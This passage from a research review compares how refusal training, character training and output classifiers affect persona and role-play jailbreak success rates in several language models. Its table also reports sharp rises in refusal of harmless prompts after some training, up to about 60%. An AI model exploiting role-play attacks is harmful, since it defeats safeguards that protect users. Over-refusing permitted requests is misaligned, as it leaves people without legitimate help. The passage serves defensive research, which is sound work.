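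The missing experiment would train the Assistant's character on harmless conversations alone, then test the model with both persona prompts and optimised suffixes. The persona prompts should include ordinary roles as well as villains, since *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that ordinary roles can change jailbreak success in either direction. Among the user-shared role prompts it tested, one for a philosophy tutor raised jailbreak success by 50 percentage points, while one for a performance engineer lowered it by 10.

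### Results by attack and level

The table below shows how often attacks succeeded and how often models refused harmless prompts. Two figures joined by an arrow are the rates before and after training, a single figure is the rate after training, and an empty cell means the study reported no separate measurement. The studies used different judges, so the figures are comparable only within a study.

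| Training | Level trained | Persona or role-play (%) | Plain request or gate attack (%) | Mixed jailbreaks (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal across personas | 60.1 → 5.4 | 12.5 → 6.5 | 45.8 → 24.2 | 5.4 → 9.1 |
| Li, Wen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal across personas | 30.2 → 5.2 | 12.5 → 7.5 | 12.5 → 2.4 | 12.8 → 17.9 |
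| Nguyen and colleagues, imitation, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | 65.0 | 56.7 | 55.5 → 47.8 | 6.0 → 59.6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | About 10–17 | About 10–17 | 55.5 → 45.3 | 6.0 → 42.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, preference, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal | At most 8.3 | At most 8.3 | 55.5 → 21.8 | 6.0 → 34.4 |
| Cheung and Yang, warmth, SmolLM3-3B | Character | | 38.0 → 51.7 | 67.2 → 76.6 | |
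| Cheung and Yang, warmth, Qwen2.5-7B | Character | | 40.3 → 49.0 | 78.5 → 32.1 | |
| Cheung and Yang, warmth, Mistral-7B | Character | | 60.7 → 36.0 | 78.1 → 78.1 | |
| Cheung and Yang, warmth, Llama-3.1-8B | Character | | 95.7 → 56.3 | 87.9 → 82.3 | |

Refusal training clearly can protect against role-play jailbreaks, at least when the role is thin or the training includes personas. The empty cells are the ones that would test the prediction about character training. Warmth is also the wrong trait for testing it, since nobody expects a warmer Assistant to be harder to displace. The Qwen results make the warmth study even harder to interpret, because the same training raised the success rate on plain requests but more than halved it on a set that combined plain requests with several kinds of attack.

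### Classifiers outside the model

A developer can also use a classifier to screen prompts before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. The classifier looks for harmful content and doesn't need to consider who is speaking. In the comparison by Li, Wen and colleagues, a defence in which a language model checks answers for harm lowered the success rate of persona attacks from 60.1% to 21.7% on Qwen and from 30.2% to about 9% on Llama. An output check catches a harmful answer only after the model has written it, and would catch the same answer if a gibberish suffix had produced it. Its success against role-play therefore doesn't show whether the model's character or its refusals failed.
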